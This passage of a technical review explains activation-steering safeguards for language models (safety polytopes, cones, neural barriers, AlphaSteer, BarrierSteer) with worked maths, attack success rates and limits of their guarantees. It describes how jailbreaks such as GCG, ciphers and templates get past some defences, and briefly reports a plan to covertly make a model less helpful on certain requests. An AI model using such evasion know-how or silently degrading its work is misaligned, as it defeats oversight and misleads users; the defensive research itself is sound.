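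However, these scores are relative, not measured in bits. For each category, the researchers divided all the values by the largest one, so the top facet always scores 1, even if it is a poor detector. If the best facet for fraud shared 0.02 bits with the fraud label and the next best shared 0.01, they would score 1 and 0.5, the same as if they shared 0.8 and 0.4 bits. The comparison does suggest that the encoder makes the facets overlap less.

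In the other test, they masked words around negative terms in BeaverTails examples about child abuse and measured how much each facet's response changed. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows the more they differ. One facet reacted most to words about kidnapping (0.37), another to sexual content (0.73) and a third to bullying (1.40). In examples about terrorism, some facets reacted to a single concept and others to several.

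These are individual examples, so they don't establish how many facets specialise. A facet may also react to a word without detecting the kind of harm the word belongs to. The evidence would be stronger if removing one facet allowed only its own kind of harm to return.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would. They trained a separate boundary for each of the 14 harm categories in WildGuardMix and used each one alone to correct Qwen2-1.5B, testing it on equal numbers of prompts from all 14. The defamation boundary reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to 3.0%, although most of the prompts had nothing to do with defamation. Even the least effective boundary, for toxic language, reduced it to 6.6%. Different kinds of harm may have a lot in common inside the model. But the researchers used a correction strength at which the same model refused most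 of XSTest's harmless questions in their HarmBench experiment, so the correction may also have simply made the model less willing to answer.

### Two planes for each category

Uehara and colleagues found that adding planes to polytopes that start from random directions mostly produced duplicates of existing planes. The number of planes that unsafe examples about discrimination or violence crossed rose in proportion to the total, but accuracy stayed the same.

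They therefore chose the starting directions from the data. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on all the hidden states, then sorted the unsafe examples of one category into clusters in the autoencoder's feature space. The direction from the origin to each cluster's centre became the starting direction of a plane. The threshold started at the lowest value any member of the cluster reached along that direction. For example, if a cluster is centred on (4, 0) and the lowest first coordinate among its members is 2.5, its plane starts as x ≤ 2.5, which puts the whole cluster on the unsafe side. Training then adjusted the planes as usual.

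With this start, two planes were best for 12 of the 14 categories on the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy was between 96% and 99% for nearly every category, with misinformation lowest at 94.9% and no result for sexually explicit content. Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 facets for defence, but their polytope had to cover all kinds of harm at once. Two planes for each of 14 categories add up to 28, which is within that range. When Uehara and colleagues trained one polytope for all categories, they gave it 36 planes.

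The clustering step chooses the "best" number of planes by silhouette score, not by accuracy. The score compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This requires at least two clusters, so two is in effect the lowest number the procedure can return. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, it also chose two planes for violence, but their accuracy was only 84.5%.

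Much of the high accuracy may come from the larger model. On Qwen3.5-9B, simple clustering without the autoencoder gave similar accuracy, though often with more planes, and the researchers did not test different numbers of planes with random starting directions. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two planes were sometimes clearly worse. They reached 83.3% on child abuse, while five planes with random starting directions reached 93.1%. All of these results concern classification, so two planes may still be too few for a working safeguard.

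### Cones instead of planes

Unsafe states might also spread out from a common point in a narrow range of directions, and a cone would then fit them more tightly than a flat face. Uehara and colleagues define a cone by an axis φ̂ of length 1, a tip a at distance ξ along that axis, and an aperture α, which is the angle between the axis and the side of the cone. A list of features z has the score

$$s(z) = (z-a)^{\top}\hat{\varphi} - \lVert z-a \rVert \cos\alpha, \qquad a = \xi\hat{\varphi}$$

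A positive score means z lies inside the cone and counts as unsafe. The safe set is everything outside all the cones, so unlike a polytope, it need not be convex.

Suppose the axis is (1, 0) and ξ is 2, so the tip is at (2, 0). The point (5, 4) lies 3 units beyond the tip along the axis and 5 units from the tip in a straight line. With an aperture of 60°, whose cosine is 0.5, the score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the point is unsafe. Narrowing the aperture to 45°, whose cosine is about 0.7, lowers the score to about −0.5 and makes the point safe.

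At 90° the cosine is zero and the second term disappears. Because the axis has length 1, the rest simplifies to the score of an ordinary facet:

$$(z-\xi\hat{\varphi})^{\top}\hat{\varphi} = \hat{\varphi}^{\top}z - \xi$$

The cone has opened out into a half-space, with a flat boundary.

Training the axis and the aperture together tends to end in this flat case. If the axis points the wrong way, widening the cone quickly catches more unsafe examples. But once the cone is wide, turning the axis hardly changes which examples fall inside, so the loss provides little signal for correcting the axis. The aperture then keeps growing until it reaches 90°.

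Three-phase training breaks this cycle by settling the axis first. The first phase trains the axis and tip while holding the aperture constant. The procedure then narrows the cone, for example by multiplying the aperture by 0.7, and trains only the aperture. The last phase trains everything together. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, a two-step schedule scored as low as 53.5% on drug abuse, close to guessing, while three phases scored at least 93% on every category. This comparison favors the three-phase schedule because it sets the worst two-step runs against the best three-phase runs.

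Even with three phases, the evidence for cones is thin. The most accurate setting ended with an aperture of 87.1°, which is almost flat. When both shapes start from the autoencoder's clusters on the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, cones average 97.0% and planes 96.9% across the 12 categories with results for both. Each shape scores higher in five of them.

Cones did better when one model covered all categories, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 94.0% for the polytope. Some of that gap probably comes from the unequal weight of the polytope's constraints rather than from shape. The weights were unequal because the polytope's directions ranged in length from 4.9 to 17.3, while every cone's axis has length 1. The researchers also tried cylinders, whose axes have length 1 too. This model reached 95.0%, although training shrank 27 of the 36 cylinders to a radius of zero, which leaves only a pair of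 flat faces for each.

### Flat or curved boundaries?

Tran and colleagues provide better evidence for curved boundaries, which they tested in a working safeguard. For each of 14 categories, they trained a barrier, a small neural network whose output should be zero or more for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The boundary it defines can take almost any shape. For comparison, they trained 14 linear barriers on the same data, each with a single flat boundary in the space of raw hidden states. They then combined each set of 14 and used it to correct Qwen2-1.5B on 1,120 new prompts.

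The result depends on how the 14 barriers are combined, for which they tried three rules:

| Rule for combining the barriers | Harmful answers, linear barriers | Harmful answers, neural barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the two most violated | 12.44% | 10.60% |
| Find the smallest correction that satisfies all of them | 8.87% | 1.82% |
| Merge all of them into one smooth barrier | 2.89% | 0.86% |

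Neural barriers did better than linear ones under every rule for combining barriers. With the smooth merge, switching from neural to linear barriers raised the number of harmful answers from about 10 to 32. But the choice of rule mattered at least as much. Linear barriers with the smooth merge did much better than neural barriers with the rule that used only the two most violated barriers. The smooth merge has a setting that controls how strongly the most violated barrier dominates. Across the values the researchers tried, the neural barriers' harmful rate ranged from 0.71% to 9.02%.

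The test covers one small model at the strongest correction setting. It counts only harmful answers, so some of the neural barriers' advantage could come from more refusals or less coherent text. The linear barriers are also simpler than the safety polytope, whose encoder already makes its boundary nonlinear.

Chen and colleagues found little need for a curved boundary on the same model, Qwen2-1.5B. Seven attacks succeeded about 0.4% of the time on average without the encoder and 0.8% with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden states may be easier to divide with flat faces because they have fewer dimensions. This would fit the encoder's large benefit on Ministral-8B.

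A flexible boundary can also defend badly. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary neural classifier of about the same size as their polytope and used it to correct hidden states in the same way. On Ministral-8B, the classifier was slightly more accurate than the polytope (92.9% compared with 90.8%). But GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that breaks its safeguards, succeeded 60% of the time against the classifier and 1.9% against the polytope. The classifier's curved boundary was good enough to detect unsafe states but not to correct them. Tran and colleagues' neural barriers also have curved boundaries, but they compute the correction differently.

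### How good can a boundary get?

A boundary of any shape can use only the information in the hidden states, and training needs enough labels to find the boundary. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how both limits change with model size and the number of labels. They trained linear activation probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 32 to a million labelled examples. These linear probes only detect, so the exact numbers do not apply to polytopes or to correction.

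The researchers built new datasets because the public ones were too easy or too small. On all 14 public safety datasets where they could run the check, a classifier using only the presence of words and word pairs could separate the two labels better than chance, in some cases perfectly. High accuracy on BeaverTails may also be partly due to vocabulary. The new datasets pair examples that are identical except for the words that decide the label. For example, one request asks which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money".

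Wu and Wei define a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random harmful example below a random harmless one. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. With plenty of labels, the error approaches a floor that depends on the size of the model. If N is the number of parameters in billions, the floor is

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here α is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the aperture of a cone. The second law describes how the error falls from 0.5 towards the floor as the number of labels D grows:

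$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fraction is the share of the distance that remains. It is 1 with no labels and approaches zero as labels are added, shrinking faster in larger models. The √N is an empirical fit and is not derived from theory.

The fitted constants for telling true statements from false ones with the Qwen2.5 models are A = 0.147, α = 0.216 and B = 3,427. The 7B model has 7.62 billion parameters, so its error floor is 0.147 × 7.62<sup>−0.216</sup>, or about 0.095. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,760 and the fraction is 3,427 / (3,427 + 2,760), or 0.55. The predicted error is then 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.55, or about 0.32. With 100,000 labels, the fraction falls to 0.012 and the predicted error to about 0.10.

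Adding labels beyond 100,000 would barely help the 7B model. A million would lower its predicted error only to 0.095, whereas moving to the 14B model with 100,000 labels would lower it to 0.086. The fit slightly underestimates the 7B model's error, which measured just above 0.10 even with a million labels.

The constants vary a great deal between tasks. These are the values for the same models and the same type of probe, which reads every layer and every token:

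| Task | A | α | B | Labels the 7B model needed for an error of 0.15 | Labels it needed for 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 330 | 920 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 16,000 | not reached with a million |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 61,000 | not reached with a million |

The last two columns come from the measured curves. For general harm, they are more reliable than the second law, whose predictions were off by as much as 0.12.

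The harm and jailbreak rows differ greatly, even though the underlying requests are essentially the same. To make the jailbreak set, Wu and Wei put the harmful and harmless requests inside 257 public jailbreak templates, such as role-play instructions, or encoded them with one of four simple methods. This raised the number of labels needed for an error of 0.15 from 330 to 61,000, and the fitted floor for the 7B model from about 0.02 to 0.11. Doubling the size of the model lowers the floor by 25% for general harm but only 13% for jailbreaks. The 72B model reached an error of 0.10 on jailbreaks with 20,000 labels, but no model reached 0.05. None of these templates or encodings was designed to fool the probe, and an attack that was could raise the error further.

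To use the laws, a developer must refit the constants for each task and model family. When fitted to a family's smaller models, the laws predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Most of the models were base models, although chat versions of Qwen2.5 followed a similar size law on the truth task.

The number of labels also affects how complex a boundary is worth training. For the truth task on Qwen2.5-32B, a probe that reads a single token at a single layer did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels. With more labels, a probe that reads every layer and has 64 times as many weights did better. The safety polytope's encoder alone has far more weights than either probe. A simpler boundary may therefore be better for a new kind of harm with only a few thousand labelled examples.

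## How is an unsafe hidden state corrected while the model writes?

When a hidden state fails the safety check, the safeguard has to replace it before the remaining layers run. The earliest corrections shifted every hidden state in the same way, so they did not need a boundary or a check. Newer methods compute a different shift for each state.

### Adding or removing a direction

Activation addition starts with two contrasting sets of examples, such as safe and unsafe answers. The designer averages the hidden states in each set and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction r, and the software adds a multiple of it to every hidden state:

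$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{safe}} - \bar{h}_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda r$$

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. If safe states average (1, 1) and unsafe ones average (3, 1), then r is (−2, 0). With λ = 1, an unsafe state at (3, 1) moves to (1, 1), the safe average. But the same correction also moves a safe state at (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

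Directional ablation removes a direction instead. It subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along r:

$$h' = h - \frac{r^{\top}h}{r^{\top}r}\, r$$

In the example, this sets the first number to zero, so (3, 1) and (1, 1) both become (0, 1). The later layers can no longer distinguish the two states, and anything else the model stored along that direction is also lost.

The effect depends on the examples used to compute r. Tran and colleagues computed it from the tokens of safe and unsafe answers. On Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, adding this direction barely changed the success rate of standard attacks (19.5% before, 19.0% after). Removing the direction lowered the rate to 13.6%, but the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, dropped from 74.2% to 49.5%.

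Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compared prompts that a model had refused with prompts it had answered, so their direction points towards refusal. They tested it on three open models with seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions, and had GPT-4o judge whether the defence had held. They ran the same tests on AlphaSteer, their own method:

| Model | Correction | Jailbreaks blocked | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K score |
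|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| | fixed direction | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 21% | 97.2% | 96% |
| | fixed direction | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 25% | 82.0% | 79% |
| | fixed direction | 99% | 6.0% | 0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% | 79% |

The fixed direction blocked nearly every jailbreak, but it made two of the models refuse almost all harmless XSTest questions and left two unable to do school mathematics. The shift must be large enough to make a model refuse the most persuasive jailbreak, and every harmless question gets the same shift.

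One remedy is to refine the direction, for example by subtracting the parts of it that cause false refusals. Another is to apply the shift only when a detector classifies the prompt as malicious. Sheng and colleagues tested one such method, CAST, which compares the hidden state with those of known malicious prompts. With CAST, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CAST mistook the problems for malicious prompts, but a badly chosen threshold could also have caused the zero scores. They were also testing CAST as a competitor to their own method.

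Anthropic briefly included fixed directions, which engineers also call steering vectors, among the safeguards of its commercial model Claude Fable 5. The model came out on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from the original card that named steering vectors as one way to make the model less effective at requests to help develop frontier language models, without the user being able to see this. The changelog of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards. In the revised text, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, such requests trigger a switch to one of Anthropic's Opus models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, attributes the change to a strongly negative reaction and adds that users can now see the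 switch. The original plan was meant to make certain answers less useful, so it is not evidence that Anthropic uses learned safe regions.

### A shift that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer has no detector and no threshold. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

The aim is for Δh to be nearly zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for malicious ones. Say two harmless prompts have the states (1, 1) and (2, 2), a malicious one has (3, 1), and r is (−2, 0). This matrix meets both aims:

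$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row computes the second number minus the first, and the second row always gives zero. Both harmless states get a shift of (0, 0), while the malicious state gets (−2, 0).

The matrix works because both harmless states lie on the same diagonal line and its first row, (−1, 1), is at right angles to that line. The directions at right angles to every harmless state form what mathematicians call a null space. Sheng and colleagues compute a projection matrix P that keeps only the part of a state that lies in this null space. For a harmless training state nothing remains, so any matrix applied after P also gives zero. They then look for a second matrix, Δ̃, that turns what remains of the malicious states into r:

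$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}} \;\lVert \tilde{\Delta} P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \tilde{\Delta} P \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$$

Each column of H_m is the state of one malicious prompt, and R repeats r in every column. The second term keeps the matrix from growing too large. This problem has an exact solution, so the matrix can be computed without gradual training.

With enough harmless prompts, the hidden states extend at least slightly in every direction, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. Sheng and colleagues therefore rank the directions by how far harmless states extend along them and treat a chosen percentage at the bottom of the ranking as the null space. Because harmless states can still extend slightly along those directions, the shift on harmless prompts is close to zero but not exactly zero.

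The null space protects only states that resemble the harmless training examples. In the small example, a harmless prompt at (2, 1) would get a shift of (−1, 0), half the full push towards refusal. Conversely, a jailbreak at (3, 3) would get no shift. This kind of miss may explain AlphaSteer's weakest result. On Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked only 63% of attacks that disguised the request with a cipher, while the fixed direction blocked all of them.

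The same idea works for models that also read images, where an attacker can hide a jailbreak in tiny changes to the pixels. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on MiniGPT-4 with no limit on how much attackers could change the image. Jailbreaks succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% under an earlier steering method.

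### Moving to the nearest safe state

AlphaSteer always pushes towards refusal. The safety polytope instead specifies which states are acceptable and leaves the model to write whatever follows from the corrected state. Chen and colleagues look for the state that meets all the constraints and differs least from the original:

$$\min_{h'} \;\lVert h - h' \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi_k^{\top} z(h') \le \xi_k \;\text{ for every facet } k$$

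Here z(h′) is the output of the concept encoder, and the distance is the sum of the absolute changes to each number. If the only constraint is x ≤ 2 and there is no encoder, the nearest safe state to (3, 1) is (2, 1), at a distance of 1. A state that already meets every constraint stays as it is.

With the encoder and 30 facets, no simple formula gives the answer. Chen and colleagues replace the strict constraints with penalties and take 100 small steps downhill on this function:

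$$\lVert h - h' \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_k \big[s_k(h')\big]_+ + \lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_k \big[s_k(h')\big]_-, \qquad s_k(h') = \varphi_k^{\top} z(h') - \xi_k$$

The second term adds a penalty for every facet that the new state still violates. The bracket with a minus sign keeps only negative scores, so the third term lowers the total when the state moves further inside the safe region.

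In the example, if λ_unsafe is 4 and λ_safe is zero, the objective is 4 at the starting state (3, 1), 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 halfway to the boundary at (2.5, 1), and 1 at the boundary state (2, 1). It rises to 2 at (1, 1), so the minimum is at (2, 1), the nearest safe state. If λ_unsafe were 0.5, the objective would be 0.5 at (3, 1) and still 1 at (2, 1), so the state would stay unsafe because the penalty would be too small to justify the move.

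Chen and colleagues chose different weights for each model. For Llama2-7B, λ_unsafe is 4 and λ_safe is 0.0001, so the correction is close to a search for the nearest safe state. For Qwen2-1.5B, λ_unsafe is 10 and λ_safe is 5,000. In the small example, a λ_safe above 1 would make the gain from each further move inwards larger than the penalty, so the state would keep moving until the 100 steps ran out. Real facet scores have a different scale, so the comparison is rough, but the correction on Qwen2-1.5B is probably much larger than the minimum.

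Tran and colleagues tested their own version of the safety polytope. They set λ_safe to 0.0001 for every model, including Qwen2-1.5B, and divided the distance term by the number of dimensions. They did check the other weight, λ_unsafe, on Gemma-2-9B, where raising it from 1 to 20 left the attack success rate between 8.0% and 8.5%.

### Cancelling the unsafe part of a step

Tran and colleagues published their own method, BarrierSteer, in February 2026 and a revised version in May. It uses the control barrier function, an engineering tool for keeping robots and vehicles within limits. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and let b be its distance from the wall in metres. Each second, b may shrink by at most a fixed share α of its current value. If α is 0.1, the car may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 10 metres away, but only 0.1 metres per second at 1 metre, so it never hits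 the wall. If b is negative, the system is already outside the safe set, and the rule requires b to rise.

For language models, b is the output of one of Tran and colleagues' neural barriers, and it is negative for states classed as unsafe. They train four barriers by default, with a loss that works much like the polytope's.

The rule also needs a speed. BarrierSteer treats each token as one unit of time and uses the change from the previous token's hidden state, h_t − h_(t−1), as the speed. It then looks for the most similar change u that obeys the rule:

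$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u} \;\lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(h_t)^{\top} u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0$$

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, and its product with u estimates how much b changes. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program. The corrected state is h_(t−1) + u*.

For the constraint x ≤ 2, the barrier is b = 2 − x and its gradient is (−1, 0). Suppose the previous state was (1, 1), the model now proposes (3, 1), and α is 0.01. The proposed change is (2, 0) and b is −1, so the condition on the first number of u is

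$$-u_x + 0.01 \times (-1) \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad u_x \le -0.01$$

The permitted change closest to (2, 0) is (−0.01, 0), so BarrierSteer corrects the state to (0.99, 1), even though the nearest safe state was (2, 1). The correction cancels the whole move to the right and leaves the state 0.01 to the left of where it was one token earlier.

With one constraint, the solution can be written as a single formula:

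$$h_t' = h_t + \frac{\big[-\nabla b(h_t)^{\top}(h_t - h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t)\big]_+}{\lVert \nabla b(h_t) \rVert^2}\; \nabla b(h_t)$$

Here the bracket is 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 and the gradient has length 1, so the formula moves (3, 1) left by 2.01, which again gives (0.99, 1). The software computes the barrier and its gradient only once, whereas the polytope's search takes 100 steps.

The previous state matters a great deal, as these cases with the same constraint and strength show:

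| Previous state | Proposed state | Nearest safe state | BarrierSteer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.99, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (0.99, 2) |
| (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (−3.01, 1) |
| (2.5, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2.49, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1) | (1.9, 1) | (1.9, 1) |

In the second case, the correction keeps the change in the second number because only movement against the barrier is corrected. In the fourth case, the corrected state is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one update may not reach the safe set, and their theorem describes progress towards it.

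The last case differs from ordinary engineering practice. The car's rule also applies inside the safe set, so it would slow the move from (1, 1) to (1.9, 1), but BarrierSteer's published algorithm changes a state only after it has crossed a boundary. The "speed" of a hidden state is also a rough stand-in for a car's speed, because a car can't jump, while the hidden states of two neighbouring words can be far apart for reasons unrelated to safety.

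The strength α affects only the step back. In the first case, raising it from 0.01 to 1 moves the corrected state from (0.99, 1) to (0, 1), but even a strength close to zero cancels the move to the right. This may be why a strength of 0.001 was enough to reduce the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2-1.5B to 0.2%. Higher strengths can make the model much less helpful.

### Merging many constraints

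The quadratic program also has a formula for two constraints, but beyond that it needs a numerical solver. Tran and colleagues avoid the solver by merging all K barriers into one:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

This log-sum-exp formula is a smooth version of the minimum. With two barriers at 1 and 2 and a smoothing setting κ of 1, the sum is 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503, and the merged barrier B is about 0.69. B is lower than either original barrier, so it is stricter than both. If B is zero or more, every separate barrier is also zero or more.

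Merging makes a safeguard easier to extend, because an operator can train a barrier for a new kind of harm and add it to the sum without retraining the others. Tran and colleagues tested 14 barriers, one for each harm category. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.77% of the prompts without a safeguard, 4.74% on average with a single barrier, and 0.86% with all 14 merged.

That result used a κ of 0.01, which makes the merged barrier far stricter than the separate ones. For K barriers that all have the same value b, the formula simplifies to

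$$B = b - \frac{\ln K}{\kappa}$$

With 14 barriers, the second term is about 0.03 when κ is 100 and about 264 when κ is 0.01. At the lower κ, a state that scored 10 on every barrier would have a merged value of about −254. The published algorithm would still leave that state alone, because it first checks each barrier separately. But once any barrier fails, the merged value determines the size of the correction. If one barrier is at −1 and the other 13 are at 10, the merged value is about −1 with a κ of 100 and about −255 with a κ of 0.01. At the strength of 1 used in this test, the correction would have to raise the merged value by at least about 1 in the first case and 255 in the second.

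Tran and colleagues argue instead that the good result comes from a low κ spreading the correction over all the barriers, while a high κ corrects only for the most violated one. Their results fit both explanations. With all 14 barriers merged at a κ of 2 or more, the model gave harmful answers to between 7.6% and 9.0% of the prompts, which is worse than a single barrier on average. Testing a high κ with a correspondingly larger strength would help separate the effect of the correction's direction from that of its size.

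Larger corrections may also damage harmless answers, and an experiment on Gemma-2-9B suggests the damage could be serious. Tran and colleagues held the strength at 0.2 and varied κ. Standard attacks never succeeded at any κ they tried, but the MMLU score fell from 71.0% at κ = 100 to 44.3% at κ = 1.

### Time per token

Tran and colleagues measured how long each correction takes on Qwen2-1.5B, using one Nvidia H200 processor and counting only tokens that needed correcting:

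| Correction | Milliseconds per corrected token |
|---|---|
| Safety polytope, 100 steps | 190.67 |
| Safety polytope, 1 step | 139.97 |
| BarrierSteer, all constraints solved together | 33.77 |
| BarrierSteer, two most violated constraints | 29.45 |
| BarrierSteer, merged constraints | 2.40 |

BarrierSteer with merged constraints is about 79 times as fast as the polytope with its usual 100 steps. Tran and colleagues attribute the polytope's slowness to its step-by-step search, but in their measurements a single step took 140 milliseconds and the other 99 added only about 51. Most of the time therefore seems to go on something other than repeating steps, and a leaner implementation might close much of the gap.

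The difference is smaller over a whole answer because writing the text itself takes time and many tokens need no correction. Generating all the answers to one set of plain harmful requests took 35 seconds without a safeguard, 39 seconds with BarrierSteer and 102 seconds with the polytope.

Merging saves more time as the number of constraints grows. With smaller barrier networks, increasing the number of barriers from 4 to 60 raised the merged version's time from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds. Solving for all the constraints together without merging them went from 25 to 275 milliseconds, mainly because the software had to compute a gradient for every barrier.

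### Why a more accurate classifier can steer worse

Every learned constraint is also a classifier, but the most accurate classifier does not always give the best corrections. Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with an ordinary neural network, which was the better classifier on both Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B but gave worse corrections. On Llama2-7B, the network classified 97.28% of test examples correctly and the polytope 91.24%. The GCG attack succeeded 30% of the time on the unprotected model, 27.1% of the time with the network's corrections and 0.4% with the polytope's.

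A classifier's accuracy measures only whether examples fall on the correct side of its boundary. A correction also needs a direction that changes the later layers' output. Suppose the hidden states of unsafe answers have a high first number, which the later layers use to produce the harmful content, and a high second number, which is only a side effect. A classifier that reads only the second number can sort every example correctly, but the correction will then lower that number until the state passes the check, without removing the harmful content.

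Chen and colleagues' explanation is roughly that there are fewer ways to change the polytope's score than a flexible network's, which can change in ways that make no meaningful difference to the rest of the model. They argue that a good defence needs a good geometric model of the hidden states, which accuracy alone does not provide.

The scale of the scores may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues trained the Llama2-7B polytope with a margin of 60, which encourages very large scores. They trained the network with the usual classifier loss, which barely improves once scores pass about 10 in either direction. If both used the same penalty weights, the network's penalty may often have been too small to outweigh the penalty for moving the state, as with the weight of 0.5 in the earlier example. Several attacks did succeed about as often as on the unprotected model, which would be expected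 if the states had barely moved.

But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the network's corrections stopped one attack. This adaptive attack succeeded 60% of the time on unprotected Llama2-7B, 2% of the time with the polytope's corrections, and never with the network's.

BarrierSteer's barriers are also ordinary neural networks, and they steer well, so flexible boundaries are not in themselves the problem. Its formula divides by the squared length of the gradient, so with a single barrier, multiplying every score by ten would not change the correction. BarrierSteer also uses a different training loss and starts from the previous token's state, and no experiment has yet shown which of these differences matters most.

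Tran and colleagues compared corrections that share one detector, which separates the effect of the correction from that of detection. On Gemma-2-9B, standard attacks succeeded 19.5% of the time against the unprotected model. Adding a fixed direction lowered that rate only to 18.2%. Removing the direction instead lowered it to 12.5%, and BarrierSteer's update lowered it to zero.

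## What do the mathematical guarantees cover?

A proof that each hidden state meets the learned constraints after correction doesn't establish that the text the user reads is safe. It also doesn't establish that the constraints are right, meaning that they sort hidden states as a careful judge would sort the corresponding answers. If the training labels were bad enough, the hidden state at every token of a bomb recipe could satisfy every constraint.

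### Safe mixtures of safe policies

The driving method behind the safety polytope has the strongest theorem, because it concerns real safety and not just a learned rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that any mixture of known safe policies is safe, provided that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. In practice, the feature averages have to be estimated from a limited number of trips, so they also prove a version that allows for errors. Suppose there are d features, n rules and k demonstrated policies. To keep the probability below δ that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds some budget by more than ε, the number of trips needed from each policy is

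$$N > \frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

With three drivers, two rules, two features, a γ of 0.9, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, this comes to about 4,800 trips per driver. With 4,096 features, it would be about 9.8 million.

The theorem limits only averages. If the budget allows one crash per thousand trips, a driver who crashes that often counts as safe. Similarly, a chatbot with this kind of guarantee could still occasionally give a user instructions for a weapon. The average also depends on who writes the prompts, so a guarantee for ordinary users would not cover an attacker who chooses every prompt.

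A language model does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the training answers include unsafe ones, the features are learned, and each point is a single hidden state. Chen and colleagues link the theorem's setting to language models by interpreting a "safe" label as a sign that a text's expected future cost stays within its budget, but this interpretation does not extend the proof to language models.

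### BarrierSteer's theorem

Tran and colleagues prove a result about hidden states themselves. Let B be the merged barrier, which is zero or more on the learned safe set, and let h and h′ be the states before and after correction. Their Theorem 1 states that the corrected change u* satisfies

$$\nabla B(h)^{\top}u^{*} + \alpha B(h) \ge 0$$

and their proof derives from this that

$$B(h') \ge e^{-\alpha} B(h)$$

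If B(h) is positive, B(h′) must be positive too, so a safe state stays safe. If B(h) is negative, the violation must shrink to at most e<sup>−α</sup> times its original size. At the default strength of α = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a reduction of only 1%. At α = 1, it guarantees 63%.

The result depends on three conditions:

- **The barriers are smooth.** Tran and colleagues meet this condition by design, because they build the barriers from smooth functions.
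- **A simple local model describes the step.** The difference between two neighbouring tokens' states has to be a good approximation of how the state is moving.
- **The barriers capture the intended kind of safety.** The inequality holds without this condition, but then it concerns only the barrier's own score. For a car approaching a wall, the barrier is the measured distance to the wall, so this problem hardly arises.

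Even when all three hold, a state can move towards the safe set and still be outside it. In the earlier example with the constraint x ≤ 2, BarrierSteer moved a state from (3, 1) only to (2.49, 1), because the previous state was (2.5, 1). The barrier, 2 − x, rose from −1 to −0.49, so the state was still unsafe. At the guaranteed minimum of 1% per token, a violation would take about 69 tokens to halve, and the model could write several sentences in that time.

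Progress may not accumulate from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues correct the state at layer 20, but the model then computes the next token's state starting from the first layer. The earlier correction can affect that new state at layer 20 only through the token the model chose. A robot's controller, by contrast, starts each step from where the last step left the robot. Tran and colleagues therefore treat their model of the dynamics as valid for a single step and check the barrier again at every token.

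The local model can fail when the state jumps far between tokens. Suppose the safe set is a circle of radius 2 around the origin, with the barrier b = 4 − x² − y². The previous state (−1, 0) is inside the circle, and the proposed next state is (4, 0), where b is −12 and its gradient is (−8, 0). At a strength of 1, the condition is −8u_x − 12 ≥ 0, so the change in x can be at most −1.5. Adding the change (−1.5, 0) to the previous state gives (−2.5, 0), which is outside the circle on the side opposite the proposed state.

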